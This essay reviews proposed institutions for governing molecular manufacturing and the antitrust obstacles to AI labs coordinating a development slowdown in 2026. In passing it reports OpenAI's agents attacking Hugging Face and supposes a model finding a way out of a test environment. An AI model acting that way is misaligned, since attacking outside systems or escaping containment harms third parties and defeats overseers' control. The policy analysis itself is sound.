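Drexler answers that purely defensive systems could protect the weaker country. Governments now face a security dilemma, in which weapons that one country buys for defense look threatening to another, and both keep buying more. Systems that could only defend would end this cycle. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* asserts that such stability is possible, but leaves the subject for further work. But in earlier military studies, Gubrud expected the attacker to have the advantage wherever the two forces mixed, and Altmann found no sign that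 defense would dominate with nanotechnology. Until engineers can show that defense would win, a much weaker country would be taking a serious risk by relying on it.

The weaker country would also need to trust the leader's promise to share. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Governments usually make promises believable by accepting a penalty for breaking them. But a penalty that looks large today might be trivial to a country whose economy had grown a thousandfold, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. Even a sincere government could lose the next election, or become more aggressive as domination became easier.

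Patell and Guest also consider ways to remove the option of domination, for example by building respect for other countries' sovereignty into AI models or designing hardware that prevents some uses. They think it would be very hard to reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. But in practice, a rival would be unsure whether such power was possible, who would get it, and how they would use it, so it might need only enough reassurance to make a preventive war look worse than waiting.

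The same arithmetic can show how much distrust abundance could overcome. Suppose a country thinks there is an even chance that its rival will break the promise to share and leave it with only 10 percent of the new total. With 50 percent growth, even a hopeless grab would be better than cooperating. With thousandfold growth, a grab would need an 81 percent chance of success, because even 10 percent of the new total would be far more than the country has now. But suppose the country fears conquest instead, and expects a broken promise to leave it with a hundredth of what it has now. The required chance of success then falls to about 15 percent, even with thousandfold growth. A promise to share would do little to calm a government that feared conquest, so it would probably want verifiable arms limits first.

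## Proposed institutions for molecular manufacturing

Inspectors would struggle to verify an arms treaty if anyone with a nanofactory could make weapons at home. In the early 2000s, several writers therefore looked for ways to govern the factories themselves. Chris Phoenix published the most detailed plan in 2002 and developed it with Mike Treder at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small research and advocacy group they founded. Other writers preferred professional guidelines, light regulation, or a ban on only the most dangerous machines.

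### Three kinds of organization

Phoenix's plan builds on *Systems of Survival*, in which Jane Jacobs describes two sets of rules that people follow at work. One is for soldiers, police officers and officials, who guard things such as land, which one side can gain only if another loses it. They may use force and deceive an enemy, but they must be loyal and refuse bribes. The other is for traders, who should be honest, keep their contracts and never use force, because both sides can gain from an exchange.

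In *Three Systems Of Ethics For Diverse Applications*, Phoenix (2002) added a third set of rules for things that people can copy at almost no cost. For example, the programmers who wrote Linux gave it away and asked only for credit. People who work this way publish what they know and cooperate easily with strangers. Phoenix calls the three kinds of organization guardian, commercial and information bodies.

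Phoenix argues that an organization becomes dangerous when it mixes the rules. In an example from Jacobs, a police department tried to be more efficient by paying officers a bonus for arrests, and the officers made many false arrests to collect it. He also blames the failure of the Soviet economy on a guardian body that tried to run commerce. A nanofactory would need all three kinds of body, because people could use it to make weapons, goods for sale, and free copies of useful designs.

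Suppose a volunteer designs an insulin pump and publishes the file so that people with diabetes can make it at home. If a health agency ran everything, its staff would be tempted to refuse permission, because the public would blame them for any death from a faulty pump but would hardly notice deaths for lack of one. A company would have no reason to supply people who couldn't pay, and the free pump would compete with its own products. A group of volunteers might release the file before anyone had tested it, and could not stop someone from altering the pump to deliver a fatal dose. In Phoenix's plan, the volunteers would design the pump and regulators would check it. Companies could still sell a version that was easier to use.

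Something similar has happened with software. Starting in 2015, people with diabetes published free programs that read a glucose sensor and automatically adjusted an existing insulin pump. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against such unauthorized systems in 2019, after a user received an overdose. In January 2023, the FDA cleared a version that Tidepool, a nonprofit, had developed from one of the free programs. Volunteers, pump makers and regulators had each filled the role they would have had under Phoenix, but the process took about eight years.

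Phoenix expected this kind of friction. He thought the biggest problem with regulating free designs might be that volunteers, who tend to dislike authority, would lose patience and build illegal factories. He hoped the long training needed to design such products would also teach responsibility, and pointed out that scientists already submit experiments on people to review boards. He did not explain who would pay to test a free design. Charities helped fund Tidepool, but a company has little reason to pay for trials of something it can't sell.

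The claim that no organization can follow more than one set of rules is too strong. Companies pay nearly half of the FDA's budget through fees, and paid employees now write most of the code at the core of Linux. These arrangements have critics, but they work tolerably well. Phoenix's argument is more convincing about specific conflicts, such as paying the police for each arrest.

Phoenix had earlier proposed a single organization for all three sets of rules. In a post for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, he and Robert Chappell described an "interlateral organization" with a branch for each set. The branches would separately answer a question, such as whether people could make mind-altering drugs at home, and then negotiate a compromise. The organization would also certify products and inspect military programs. By December 2002, Phoenix thought that even separate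 branches would be difficult to run within one organization, because leading soldiers is so different from leading traders or volunteers. He now wanted separate organizations with clearly divided responsibilities.

### The restricted nanofactory

These organizations would share one system of factories, much as governments, companies and hobbyists share the internet. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposed building this system around a relatively large, self-contained, centrally controlled nanofactory. It would make only approved designs, and people could use it widely because the machine itself would not be inherently dangerous.

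Size matters because inspectors can keep track of a tabletop machine more easily than billions of microscopic ones. The parts of a large factory would also be harmless on their own. To spread through the environment as "grey goo", a tiny machine would have to move around, protect itself with a shell, carry its own blueprints and computer, break down whatever chemicals it found, and build a copy of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the center making this point. A nanofactory's tiny fabricators would do only the building, and would stop working if removed.

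The remaining danger is what people choose to make. Phoenix wanted the machines designed so that they wouldn't make certain weapons, drugs or tiny robots, and would make commercial designs only on their owners' terms. Within those limits, volunteers could invent products and give them away. But if officials had to approve every new chair and bicycle, they would soon fall years behind. Approving components instead could be much faster. American regulators already do something similar with common nonprescription medicines. They publish a list of permitted ingredients, doses and labels, and a company that follows it doesn't need separate approval for each product.

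### Why Phoenix wanted to supply it widely

Phoenix thought people who could not get legal nanofactories would want them enough to buy illegal ones. A small factory can make a bigger one, and a big one can make thousands of copies, so he considered smuggling impossible to prevent. Illegal machines would presumably have no controls, so no one could regulate or tax their products or collect royalties on them. He concluded that even police forces and companies should want everyone to have a legal machine, with no added royalties or taxes on at least some products.

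The machine's price would also matter, because a smuggler who spent about $10 copying Freitas's $4,400 nanofactory could sell the copy for $440, a tenth of the official price and 44 times the cost.

Canada had a similar problem with cigarettes. High taxes encouraged so much smuggling that by 1993 perhaps 30 percent of the market was illegal. The next year, the federal government and several provinces cut their taxes sharply. Smuggling fell, but smoking declined more slowly in the provinces that had cut taxes than in the others. Generous legal supply can shrink a black market, but it can also increase the harm that the restriction was meant to prevent.

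Cheap legal machines also wouldn't stop people from seeking illegal ones if they wanted a weapon that the legal machines were locked against making. Fewer other people would buy illegal machines, which might help the police find the dangerous buyers. But the police would have to find nearly all of them, because at Phoenix's pace of copying, one unlocked factory could become millions within a day. Hackers might break the locks on factories, as they broke the encryption on DVDs in 1999, about three years after the discs went on sale, and an unlocked factory, unlike a copied film, could make more factories.

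Even if the locks worked, a central authority that approved every design would itself have a monopoly. Treder wrote in November 2006 that responsible use of the technology meant preventing a monopoly by any nation, bloc or company. A government that captured the authority could stop people from making printing presses as well as guns, and a mistake or a break-in at that one office could affect every factory in the world.

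Dividing power as Phoenix suggested would help. For example, a guardian body might be allowed to refuse designs only on published safety grounds, with its refusals open to appeal in an independent court, and other organizations might run the factories. But whoever held the keys to the locks would still have enormous power. The restricted nanofactory looks like a good safeguard against accidents and a plausible way to keep most customers out of the black market. It seems much less likely to stop determined attackers or a government that wants control for its own purposes.

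### Guidelines, light regulation and a narrow ban

A workshop in Monterey, California, took a less centralized approach in February 1999. The Foresight Institute helped organize it, and Drexler attended. The institute turned the fourth version of the resulting guidelines into scorecards for developers to assess themselves, and released the sixth in 2006, in time to present it at a US Senate committee's meeting on nanotechnology.

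An early version of the proposed guidelines for molecular manufacturing would prohibit artificial machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment, and would require developers to be able to trace any that could copy themselves elsewhere. Insurers could offer discounts to organizations that certified their compliance. Only developers who accepted the guidelines would have access to the most advanced technology, but anyone could buy the finished products.

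*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) describes ways to build safety into the machines. A factory could be designed to store no instructions of its own and to work only while it receives encrypted ones from outside. Or it could depend on a substance that doesn't exist in nature, so it would stop working if it escaped.

Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who took part in the workshop, made the legal case for this approach in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003), modeling it on the early regulation of biotechnology. In the early 1970s, the biologist Paul Berg postponed an experiment with tumor viruses and *E. coli* bacteria because colleagues feared it might create an infectious cancer. Scientists then called for a pause on the riskiest experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to write safety guidelines. These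 became official rules for research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and many private companies followed them voluntarily. The feared epidemics never came, the NIH relaxed the rules, and the industry grew.

Reynolds thinks professional norms worked partly because colleagues notice misconduct that officials would miss. He also warns that very strict laws can leave people with less protection. By 1990, American workplace rules on toxic substances covered only ten chemicals, partly because the law made each rule so burdensome that officials issued hardly any.

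Reynolds rejects putting the research under military secrecy for similar reasons. In 1953 a scientist who had left the US atomic program did weapons calculations in his own laboratory and asked the government for a safe to keep them in. The request caused an uproar, because he no longer had security clearance and had broken the law by creating the information. Reynolds expects such rules to cause even more trouble in nanotechnology, where more people have the knowledge and the equipment is cheaper.

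The comparison with biotechnology has an important weakness. The Asilomar scientists were mainly worried about accidents, whereas Reynolds himself says the real problem with nanotechnology is deliberate abuse. Professional disapproval does little to stop someone who wants to cause harm. It also works best within a fairly small profession whose members know and depend on each other. If Phoenix's factories were in millions of homes, most of their users would have no professional reputation to lose.

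In 2000, Robert Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building nonbiological machines that could forage for materials and copy themselves without outside help. Computer simulations would remain legal. Freitas and Merkle later argued for a moratorium or ban on the most dangerous systems, with lighter rules for safer ones. They compared this to the way governments regulate things that burn or explode. Anyone can buy a highway flare, only licensed professionals may use some larger fireworks, and treaties limit nuclear weapons to a few countries.

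Freitas's narrow ban avoids one of Reynolds's main objections to banning nanotechnology. A broad ban would also cover much of chip manufacturing and biotechnology, while a ban on only the final device would let researchers do most of the work legally and finish it in secret. The machines Freitas would ban have little commercial or military use, so few legitimate researchers would want to finish one in secret. But a ban limited to such machines leaves out a bigger danger. Drexler and Phoenix argued in 2004 that ordinary weapons would be easier to build than self-copying machines and would attract more investment. A factory that made only drones and missiles would not violate Freitas's ban.

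### What happens if a country stays out

In October 2003, Phoenix and Treder called for an international body to oversee molecular manufacturing. According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), no existing organization could manage all the benefits and risks. The body would have to balance inventors' freedom to give designs away, companies' intellectual property, and security threats that crossed borders. The proposals differ most in how much they depend on every country taking part:

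| Proposal | Who decides | How cheating comes to light | If one country stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global administration (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology) | An international body | Inspections, and factories that reject unapproved designs | It could supply unlocked factories to everyone else |
| Self-regulation (Jacobstein) | Developers, with some government oversight | Traceable machines, certification and monitoring | Countries with overly strict rules fall behind |
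| Light regulation (Reynolds) | Scientists and national regulators | Colleagues notice misconduct | Others can still develop countermeasures |
| Narrow ban (Freitas and Merkle) | Governments, according to the danger | Monitoring for illegal machines | Others need defenses ready in advance |

The global administration depends most on full participation. In the earlier plan for a single organization, Phoenix said that every major industrial country would have to be represented and see joining as in its own interest. But as more countries joined, a country that stayed out could gain more by selling unrestricted factories. The administration would need some way to punish that country, which might well be a nuclear power.

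Reynolds raises a similar objection to a complete ban. If it stopped 99.999 percent of research but missed a few secret projects in hostile countries, those countries would have the technology and everyone else would lack the means to respond. This is a strong argument against banning all research but a weaker one against restricting home factories, since governments could keep researching defenses while limiting what households could make.

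Freitas and Merkle also quote Reynolds's prediction that attempts to control nanotechnology, biotechnology or AI would drive research underground, where scientists would have less oversight. His example is Britain's 1875 ban on private experiments with explosives and rockets, which he says led to German missiles bombarding London instead of British missiles bombarding Germany. This example only partly supports him. The German army did recruit members of amateur rocket clubs, which British law discouraged. But the army also paid for the missiles, and British law would not have stopped the British government from doing the same.

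Working defenses would help against a country that stayed out. Freitas thought they were feasible but would take a lot of effort to develop. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted researchers to give up some lines of work, replied that a shield against self-copying machines seemed too dangerous to deploy. Jacobstein accepts that such a shield might be hacked and might attack the wrong things, as an immune system sometimes does. He recommends several independent layers of protection, though attackers would keep trying to defeat them.

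None of the proposals has a reliable way to find a hidden factory. Reynolds points out that nanotechnology researchers often build their own microscopes and can easily work in an ordinary laboratory. Light regulation would suffer least if one country refused to take part, because it requires the others to give up little, but it would also do the least to stop that country.

### What governments actually regulated

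Several of these writers thought new institutions would be needed fairly soon. In August 2003 Phoenix saw "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). Treder estimated that creating a global administration could take twenty years, and concluded that work had to start at once. Treder (2006) also warned that last-minute policy might worsen the problems.

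Twenty years later, neither the technology nor the administration existed. The three-decade forecast runs to 2033, but in 2026 the most advanced experiments still place carbon on a surface two atoms at a time. The center gathered more than 60 experts to study policy, according to WorldChanging's *Revolution in a Box*. In an August 2008 column for Nanotechnology Now, Treder wrote that it was time to step back and look at the bigger picture. GiveWell found in 2015 that only a few small nonprofits were working specifically on the subject.

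The missed date weakens the case for creating the institutions in 2003, though it doesn't show that they were badly designed. An international agency with nothing to inspect would probably have lost its funding and staff, or found something else to regulate. Writing safety principles cost far less, and their drafters could revise them as they learned more.

Meanwhile, governments were dealing with the nanotechnology that companies were selling. In August 2003, the month of Phoenix's forecast, the US nanotechnology program formed a working group on environmental and health effects, according to the National Academies' *A Matter of Size* (2006). People might inhale tiny particles or absorb them through the skin, and some particles might reach the brain. US spending on research into these risks rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, about 5 percent of the program's budget.

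*Settling into the midstream* (Bosso, 2016) reviewed nearly 90 papers on governing nanotechnology. Scholars at first worried that nanotechnology posed unique problems and that the public might turn against it, as many people had with genetically modified food. They later paid more attention to weaknesses in existing law, especially the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. That law exempted about 62,000 chemicals already in use from systematic testing and let companies keep much of their safety information secret. A 1991 court ruling on asbestos limited the law so severely that regulators stopped trying to use it to remove substances from the market.

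The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried self-regulation in 2008 and 2009 by asking companies to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they made, but it learned little. A company that reported a possible danger might invite regulation or lawsuits, while a competitor that kept quiet avoided both. Bosso thinks voluntary programs need the threat of compulsory rules behind them, and in 2017 the EPA made reporting compulsory. The EPA's experience weakens the case for the Foresight guidelines, which depend heavily on companies' willingness to cooperate. The biotechnology rules had stronger enforcement because scientists who ignored them could lose their funding.

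Bosso expected fundamental reform only after a crisis, such as the one that followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. But in 2016, after years of deadlock, Congress passed a more modest reform of the 1976 law with surprisingly little opposition. It required safety reviews of chemicals already on sale and narrowed what companies could claim as secret. In 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban the only form of asbestos still used in the United States.

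Bosso also concluded that regulators should usually ask what a product does, not whether it contains nanotechnology. A material that kills microbes counts as a pesticide under existing law, and one that delivers medicine to the brain counts as a drug. The same principle would cover most of what a nanofactory made. The homemade insulin pump would still be regulated as a medical device, and a gun as a firearm. But regulators couldn't use the principle to decide how to treat the factory itself, which could make either one. Phoenix's ideas would be most useful for regulating the factory, if anyone builds one.

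Umbrello and Baum assessed whether molecular manufacturing would do more good than harm. They thought the largest benefit might come from cheap solar panels and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Cheap precision weapons might also persuade governments to give up nuclear arms. But small groups could build dangerous arsenals, and faster computers could leave people less time to make advanced AI safe. They tentatively expected a net benefit but reached no firm conclusion, because so much depended on how governments managed the technology. They recommended that anyone funding the research also invest in governing it.

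Umbrello and Baum suggest that negotiators could learn from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014. Those talks are a discouraging model, since they produced no treaty in more than a decade. Umbrello and Baum also suggest a possible answer to the problem of hidden factories. Molecular manufacturing could make tiny, cheap sensors, which governments might use to watch for secret weapons programs or groups developing risky AI, though the sensors would also let an oppressive government watch everyone else.

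## Antitrust law, licensing and the pace of AI development

Nobody has had to try the institutions that Phoenix and others designed for nanofactories, but the argument over new rules for AI has already reached the courts. In 2026 several AI companies wanted to slow AI development together, and the US Sherman Act of 1890 appeared to forbid it. This is the clearest current test of whether a new technology needs new competition rules, because the dispute concerns one specific law and the officials who enforce it have said what they think it allows.

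### Why a lab may race when it would rather not

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that pace, if a lab stopped for six months, its rivals' models would be able to complete tasks nearly three times as long by the time it resumed.

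Suppose two labs each score the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Lab races | 4 | 2 |

Suppose two AI labs each choose whether to race or slow down, and each scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' position this way. A 2023 open letter asked every lab to pause for six months, and tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

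Labs that fear an accident enough may score the outcomes differently. If the danger led a lab to score racing alone at 2.5 instead of 4, it would prefer to slow down as long as its rival did too. The labs would then need a reliable way to verify that the others had slowed, but they would not need penalties. Anthropic said in an essay published in June that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, which fits this preference. It is hard to know how much weight to give such a promise, because a company gives up nothing by making it while nobody can verify a slowdown.

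Labs have also slowed down on their own, which the simple dilemma doesn't predict. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on its next-generation model, according to Holland & Knight. Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January. Amodei called that six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If he is right, a lab can delay for weeks on its own without falling too far behind, but probably not for a year.

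### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors case by case under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output.

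Antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output because doing so has the same effect as fixing prices. If every oil company agrees to pump less, the price rises even if they never discuss prices. A joint pause by AI labs looks similar, because subscribers would keep paying for a model that competition would otherwise have replaced with a better one.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output per se because they are so likely to harm competition. It nevertheless judged the college sports association's limits on televised football under the rule of reason, since teams can't play each other without agreeing on some things. The association still lost, because its limits raised prices and left viewers with fewer games. A court might not apply the rule of reason to AI labs that agreed to slow development, since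 each lab can sell a model without the others' help. Holland & Knight think a court would view the labs much more favorably if they funded safety research together and set their timetables separately.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes an agreement among AI developers to pause even harder to defend. The engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already chosen competition, and the Court would not let makers of dangerous products stop competing in order to protect the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a closely monitored AI pause, because the catastrophic risks fall largely on people who are not party to any sale.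 That is possible, but badly designed bridges also endanger people who never hired the engineer, and the Court still rejected the engineers' safety defense.

Courts have some reason to be suspicious when AI rivals say they are cooperating for everyone's safety, and to ask exactly what the companies have agreed to. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers, accusing them of using a joint research program on smog to delay pollution controls. The carmakers had presented the program as a service to public health. They settled without admitting the accusation.

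### A pause in three forms

Felstead considers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposal the most developed plan for a pause. Labs would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed a test, its lab would stop work on it and notify the other labs, which would pause work on similar models. Work would resume once the labs had investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

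In the voluntary form, each lab decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure holds it to the plan. This form carries little legal risk because Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements, and the labs make none. But a lab that ignored a rival's warning would lose only some of its reputation.

A pause is more likely to last if the labs commit to each other by contract, but a court might well treat that contract as a plain limit on output and rule it illegal per se.

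In the auditor-run form, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. Separate contracts have not always protected companies from antitrust liability. Five large publishers each signed a separate contract with Apple to sell e-books, and in 2015 an appeals court held that Apple had organized a conspiracy to raise prices.

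A duty to notify, a way to verify compliance and a penalty for cheating would make a pause credible, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that the labs had an agreement. Even a lab that expected to win might not want to spend years in court. Private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause.

### The waiver request and the lawsuit

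The employees' letter of July 2026 did not ask any company to slow down yet. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

On September 12, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The second step raised the antitrust problem because it might involve rivals limiting how much computing power they used for training or how far they let AI improve AI.

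Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. But they did not all want the waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

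"Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told an audience in Washington, meaning that large companies might use both to keep smaller ones out. Amodei had asked only for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

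On September 18, four subscribers to chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google filed a proposed class action against the companies, *Buist v. Anthropic*. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and instead treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They object to rivals replacing individual responsibility with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own, and they don't argue that the safety concerns are fake.

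The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Executives can praise the same idea without promising each other anything, and Bloomberg reported that the talks Lehane described seemed to be about safety rather than a slowdown. Google also later released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, which a company that had agreed to hold back would be unlikely to do.

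An offer to a competitor can create antitrust risk even when it is made in public. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only rival how the two companies could end a price war. A lab that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do is taking a similar risk, whatever its motives.

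The plaintiffs also use the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew coordination might be illegal. If that argument succeeds, companies will have less reason to ask the government before they act. Still, since a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned together against truckers, the Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly lobby for a law, even one that restricts competition. The labs can therefore jointly ask Congress for a limit on the pace of AI development, as long as they don't privately agree to one while they wait.

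### Whether existing law is enough

Several past and present antitrust officials, whose remarks Mondaq collects, think AI companies need no special treatment. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said existing laws on dangerous and defective products already apply to AI. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, said anyone at a frontier lab with a concrete concern would get a meeting.

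Woodward mentioned a 2014 policy statement as a possible template. In it, the two federal antitrust agencies told companies that they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signatures of malicious software, as long as they did not share prices or business plans. On the same principle, a lab could warn its rivals that a model had found a way out of a common type of test environment. The principle would not cover telling rivals when the lab planned to release its next model and asking them to hold theirs back.

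When these officials say existing law is enough, they mean that companies may share warnings and slow down individually, not that rivals could lawfully agree on a pause. Kanter sees no need for such an agreement. Amodei disagrees with them mainly about whether a joint slowdown is desirable, and only partly about what the Sherman Act allows.

There is still a good case for narrow guidance, because companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if they fear a lawsuit. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, and one noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But many wanted the agencies to explain what they would permit. Several suggested the Justice Department's business review letters, in which it tells a company whether it intends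 to challenge a specific plan. The agencies can respond quickly if they choose. In March 2020 they promised to answer within seven days when companies asked about cooperating against the pandemic.

Guidance explains how federal officials will use their discretion, and a court may find it persuasive, but it does not stop subscribers from suing. A statutory safe harbor could protect companies that met fixed conditions. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed one for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take companies' data. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, their proposal has gone into the annual defense bill. It would settle the question for information sharing, the easier case, but would not reduce the legal risk of a joint pause.

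The Defense Production Act of 1950 might protect AI companies that agree to slow development. Under the Act, the government can approve agreements between competitors that help national defense, and the companies can then use that approval to defend themselves against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies. But Congress wrote the law to increase production, which makes it an odd basis for an agreement to slow AI development.

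### Making the slowdown a legal duty

A statute requiring every lab to stop when a model crossed a danger threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem, because the labs would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with each other. It would also change their incentives, since a lab that raced would face a penalty instead of winning the market.

The government has so far relied on requests and improvised orders. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Later that month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved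 the right to reconsider. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request. Together these measures worked much like a licensing system, but no statute set out how a company could get a license. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the export controls, and a legal technology company sued.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of six companies signed on September 29, is more orderly but voluntary. Each company promised internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the process. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Audits may therefore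 begin before anyone has set the standards.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The president's signature would not protect them if those meetings led to an agreement on the pace of AI development. In 1940, oil companies told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to prop up gasoline prices. The Court answered that the officials' approval was no defense unless Congress had authorized them to give it.

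Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes Amodei's November plan, which would put binding duties on the labs. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside each company, and models would have to meet safety thresholds before the company went further. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic now applies a 14-day wait to itself, with an exception for safety research.

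The waiting period would matter most if AI development became very fast. If a lab needs nine months to build each new model, a 90-day wait stretches that to about a year. If AI cut the building time to a week, the lab could produce 52 generations a year with no wait, about 17 under Anthropic's 14-day rule, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. None of these rules limits how much better each generation may be, so a lab could make fewer and larger improvements. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI thinks even the 90-day wait would allow too fast a pace, and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

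A bill planned by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The ban would also require a definition of superintelligence, which is difficult to write. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a summary of the planned bill defined it partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Today's models already do that in some fields and not in others, so a company and a regulator could interpret the definition very differently.

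The bipartisan Frontier Act, introduced in July, is more moderate. It would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That is a high bar, since a gradual loss of control might never look imminent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's authors, is reworking it to add disclosure and audits for AI that helps to build new AI.

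Any of these bills would struggle to get enough votes. After the midterms, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 seats in the House. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump.

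### Who would control the speed limit

Ferguson's worry about moats applies to licensing as well as to the waiver. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares licensing to letting makers of brand-name drugs design an approval process too expensive for any generic drug to pass. A common answer is to apply the rules only to the most powerful models, so that small companies avoid the cost. But a newcomer would then face the full cost just as it came close enough to compete, while the established labs would already have lawyers and evaluators.

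Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, suspects Anthropic of the opposite fault. Bullock agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, but notes that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Either suspicion could be right, and a company might want rules that burden its rivals but hardly constrain itself. Bullock sensibly suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

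Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, think approving models one at a time will fail even if everyone is sincere. Nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies could carry on much as before, with official approval. This is a strong objection to relying on tests alone, but a weaker one to a waiting period, which gives people time to discover what the tests missed.

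Regulators also need limits. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could shut it off. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a judge found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public. An agency with the power to block models could do the same more easily. A licensing law would therefore need published criteria, reasons for each refusal and a quick appeal to a court.

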